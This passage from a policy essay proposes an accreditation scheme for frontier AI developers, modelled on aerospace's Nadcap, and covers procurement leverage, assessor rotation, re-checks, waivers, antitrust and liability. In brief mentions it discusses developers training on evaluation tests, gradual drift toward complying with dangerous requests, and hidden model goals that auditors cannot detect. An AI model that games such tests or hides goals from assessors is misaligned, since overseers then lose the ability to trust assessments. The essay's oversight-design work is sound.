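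The clause's effect depends heavily on its scope. The narrowest version would cover only the models that agencies use, including those they buy through a cloud company. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models. These three resellers could therefore pass the condition on for much of the government. A wider version would cover any AI that a contractor uses on federal work, and the widest would cover everything the contractor does.

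The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests how powerful the widest version could be. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that every federal contractor might have to certify that it had no exposure to Anthropic's products. The Standard reports that an Anthropic executive told the court the company could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. A safety requirement shouldn't go that far. The chatbot an aircraft maker uses in its canteen has little to do with the safety of a weapon, and a clause that treated them alike would lead to waivers and lawsuits. The middle version, which covers work the government pays for, would be easier to defend and might still be strong enough.

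Other buyers could join voluntarily. Suppose banks account for 4% of a developer's sales and state governments for 1%. On revenue of $50 billion, together they would put $2.5 billion at stake, several times what a federal agency could threaten alone. Banks have a reason to join because they must answer to their regulators when a supplier's software fails. States have less money but are already interested in auditing, as the Illinois law shows.

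Insurers could also put pressure on developers by charging unaccredited ones more or refusing to cover them. Anthropic warns in its own filing of liabilities that insurance may not cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments settle insurers' outstanding requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and require frontier developers that sell to government to have explicit cover. Insurers would have good reason to read a developer's audit if they had to pay for its accidents. The nuclear operators' mutual insurer supports that industry's private inspections in roughly this way.

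### Sixty-five buyers and 4,600 suppliers

Even with enough sales at stake, a government couldn't copy Nadcap directly, because the two markets have very different structures.

| | Aerospace special processes | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 65 expert subscribers that require accreditation | 28 federal agencies with AI contracts in 2026, none of which requires it |
| Suppliers | About 4,600 | A handful of developers |
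| Average share of suppliers lost if one fails | About 0.02% | 20%, if there are five |
| Where most of the experts work | At buyers, suppliers and audit bodies | At the developers |
| Published specifications | Many, built up over decades | None that limit a frontier model's behaviour |

Brookings, a Washington research institute, counts 441 federal agencies. Most of them probably have nobody who could judge a report on a frontier model.

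Having few suppliers makes exclusion harder, partly because each one is large and partly because they may all fail the same criterion. AI developers train their models in similar ways, so a criterion that one can't meet may be one that none can meet, and the government would then have to drop the criterion or stop buying. If failures were unrelated and each of five developers had a 30% chance of failing, all five would fail only about once in 400 times. Heat treaters vary much more, so the primes can reject the worst shops and still have others to use. But an agency that uses a model for ordinary office work may be able to switch to another in days, whereas a prime can need months to approve a new shop.

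Having so few assessors and developers also weakens the usual remedies for auditor capture. If three assessment firms are assigned at random to five developers, a developer will get the same firm again about every three years, so the firm may still want to stay on good terms with that developer. Developers may also object that an assessor has just seen a rival's secrets. Some of these objections will be genuine, but a developer that can veto assessors can effectively choose its own. The scheme owner should rule on each objection and publish how often each developer objects.

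The shortage of expert buyers matters most when a committee writes the criteria. At Nadcap, a supplier that proposes a weak test has to persuade engineers from Boeing and Rolls-Royce, whose companies will use the parts. An AI committee with a few generalist procurement officers and several dozen specialists from the developers would probably adopt whatever criteria suited the specialists. If the officials wrote the criteria alone, they might demand evidence that proves nothing. A government would do better to gather its experts in one place, such as its AI testing centre, and have them draft the criteria for every agency.

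### A candidate scheme

A non-profit scheme owner could run the programme under government supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed US companies. The government would give final approval to the proposed body's standards. The scheme owner would keep the list of approved developers but wouldn't decide what an agency buys.

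Government technical staff would draft the criteria, and a committee would vote on them. Buyers, including any banks and states that had agreed to use the scheme, would have just over half the votes, and developers and independent researchers would share the rest. The first criteria would cover only what an assessor can determine now, such as who can copy a model's weights, whether the developer ran the tests it promised, and how it handles incidents. Each criterion would state what evidence is enough to meet it. Every criterion would expire after a year unless the committee renewed it, which should keep outdated ones from staying in force just because no one removed them.

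The depth of the assessment would depend on the use. Schoemaker recommends this approach and criticises earlier federal guidance for setting the same minimum practices for an AI-guided sorting arm on an assembly line as for an AI-guided missile seeker. Under this scheme, office software might need only a signed declaration about the developer's controls. A system that helps decide benefits would need a limited audit of the developer (AAL-1), and one used in military operations would need a moderate-assurance audit (AAL-2).

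Developers would pay a fixed fee into a pool, and the scheme owner would assign each assessor at random from the qualified firms without a conflict of interest. Assessors would rotate every two years rather than sooner, because learning how a developer works takes months. The pool would also pay for re-checks, which the Gujarat experiment used alongside random assignment and central payment. The scheme owner should re-check a fifth of the criteria at every developer, because with five developers, re-checking one audit in five would cover only one audit a year. If each audit had 40 criteria, a second team would repeat eight of them without seeing the first team's answers. Across five developers, that would give 40 re-checks a year, enough for a rough estimate of how often assessors are wrong.

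The approval would cover a named version of a model, the filters and tools around it, and the developer's internal controls. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. The scheme could put this into practice as follows:

| Change | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| New wording in the model's standing instructions | Automated tests run the same day, and the approval continues if the model passes |
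| Further training of the approved model | Automated tests run before release, and the assessor reviews the change within 14 days |
| A more capable model, or a new power such as running code | The approval doesn't cover the new version until the assessor has repeated the relevant tests |
| A serious incident or a weakened safeguard | The developer gives notice within 72 hours, and affected uses stop until a review |

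A public register would show who assessed each developer, when and to what level, what the assessment left out, and how many findings remained open. The government's experts would see the full report, so redacting the public version wouldn't keep information from the buyer.

If a developer didn't correct a serious finding, agencies would first stop adding new uses, then stop placing new orders, and finally remove the model. An official who isn't responsible for the purchasing programme should make these decisions. Schoemaker also wants the government to decide on final approval even when private assessors do the work. An agency could still get a waiver, but a named official would have to sign it, give a reason and set an end date. The scheme owner would publish the number of waivers each quarter, including the number for classified systems.

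### Three difficult cases

If a developer updated its model every month and each update needed a new limited audit, the fees alone would come to at least $3.6 million a year, and the next version would often arrive before the assessor had finished with the last. The table of changes avoids this by reserving the slow work for big changes, but small changes can still add up. If each update could make the model up to one percentage point more likely to comply with dangerous requests without triggering a review, the model could be 12 points more likely to comply after 12 updates. The automated tests should therefore compare each version with the last one that an assessor fully examined, rather than with the previous month's version. The scheme owner would also need to replace some of the tests regularly to keep the developer from training on them.

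Biddle reports that prototypes built under the 2025 agreements became the basis of AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. If one such system worked only with one developer's model and the developer failed its assessment, the Pentagon would probably keep using it. The waiver would at least record who made that decision. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could remove the model's most dangerous permissions, require a person to approve more of its actions and send in its own testers. But the best remedy is to require in the original contract that the system work with a second model and that operators practise switching to it once a year. Without a prepared replacement, the scheme will work badly in this case however the suspension rules are worded.

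A ten-person firm that sells a document-checking tool built on another company's model can't show an assessor the model's weights or training records, because it doesn't have them. It should be able to rely on the approval the developer received for the model and have an assessor examine only what it adds, such as its instructions to the model, the data it connects and the actions it allows. The cost could then be closer to that of the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme for contractors, for which Schoemaker gives official estimates of about $14,300 a year for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside assessment and certification. A vendor with a 20% profit on $500,000 in federal sales makes $100,000. It could pay $37,000 with difficulty, but a $300,000 audit would drive it out of the federal market. Someone must also test the model and the vendor's tool together, since connecting them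 can create new risks.

If the vendor uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, some criteria no longer make sense, such as checking who can copy the weights. But the downloaded version stays the same until the vendor replaces it, so its test results stay valid longer. Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies complained that GSA's revised AI clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). An accreditation scheme that assumes every model has a cooperative developer could exclude open-source AI by accident.

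### What could go wrong?

Officials may take approval to mean that a model is safe. A government that stopped its own tests because a developer had passed would be worse off than before. Even if the register listed everything the assessor left out, busy buyers would still look only for the developer's name. Calling the result a "controls assessment" would help a little. Publishing the re-check results would help more, since a buyer who knows that assessors overlook one serious fault in five has a reason to keep testing. Officials could still be misled, especially about hidden goals, which no assessor can currently rule out.

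Accreditation could also hurt new companies. A $1 million audit is 0.002% of OpenAI's revenue, but 2% for a developer with $50 million in sales. Desai argues that requirements should match the risks and remain practical for smaller firms. The government could pay for a small developer's first assessment, which would cost little compared with losing a competitor. It shouldn't lower the standard for a small company with a dangerous model, because a stolen copy does the same damage regardless of who trained it.

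The shortage of assessors is a more manageable problem for AI than the Pentagon's experience suggests. The Pentagon's cybersecurity programme started with fewer than 100 assessment firms for tens of thousands of contractors, whereas frontier AI has only a few developers. If each audit took three experts a full year and re-checks added 20% to the work, five developers would need 18 experts. Finding 18 is possible, but keeping them may be harder because developers can offer much higher salaries. Assessing small vendors would take many more people, although most of that work would be ordinary software auditing.

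Antitrust law sets limits on private buyers who join in. The American Gas Association refused its seal of approval to a ceramic burner, and gas companies would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The burner's maker sued, alleging that its competitors had influenced the tests, and in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) the Supreme Court let the case go ahead. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court upheld a verdict against a steel-pipe company that had helped to pack a standards meeting with voters to keep plastic electrical pipe out of a building code. Shared standards are still legal, but these cases are a good reason to publish the criteria, balance the votes, hear appeals and let each bank decide for itself whether to require approval. Developers on the committee should also not discuss prices or release dates, because an agreement among competitors to delay their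 products is much riskier than a customer's demand for an audit.

The political objection is harder to answer. An administration that dislikes a company could add a criterion that only that company fails, or interpret a vague one so that it fails. According to Will, vendors were already worried about the "unbiased AI principles" in GSA's draft. To limit this risk, the scheme could require a two-thirds vote for new criteria, base every question on a published specification and give a failed developer a quick appeal to someone outside the administration. Including states and banks would also help, since they would have less reason to go along with an administration's hostility to a company. These measures can protect a developer from a biased assessment, but they wouldn't stop the government from refusing to buy for some other reason, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

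Finally, a developer with no government customers can ignore the accreditation requirement, and a foreign developer may not want American contracts. A developer that uses its most dangerous model only internally can also ignore the requirement, unless it sells another model to the government and the approval covers the company's internal use as well. Purchasing power can't solve this, so a government that thinks the risk is serious needs a law that applies to everyone who trains dangerous models.

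### Government testing and lawsuits

A government could test the models itself. Its testers wouldn't depend on fees from developers, and they could use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking that no private firm should have. GSA's clause already gives agencies the right to run tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute has examined models before release. Government testing is probably better than private assessment for questions such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

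Government testing has its own weaknesses. A testing centre needs scarce experts who will work for government salaries, and a budget cut or a change of minister can end its work quickly. A government eager to use a model may be reluctant to publish a bad result. Tests of a finished model also show little about who can steal its weights or whether staff ignore alarms, so the government would also have to send inspectors. The accreditation scheme could leave the most sensitive tests to the government and let private assessors examine the company's controls.

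Liability would make detailed criteria unnecessary. A developer that had to pay for the harm it caused would choose its own precautions and have a reason to keep them up to date. This works reasonably well for moderate harm with an obvious cause, but badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer could remove the risk for $5 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. But a company with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it would save money by taking the risk.

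The law is also unsettled. Franzen reports that Anthropic considers it unclear when an AI agent's actions could legally bind the organisation that uses it, or whether the limits on liability in its contracts will hold. Courts may need years to settle these questions, while developers release new models every few months. Accreditation could help by preserving test records that victims would otherwise struggle to obtain.

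But accreditation could also make some lawsuits harder to win. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from certain claims over defective designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers known to the maker but not to the government. A developer might argue that its accreditation counts as this approval. The contract should therefore state that passing the assessment doesn't mean the government has approved the model's design.
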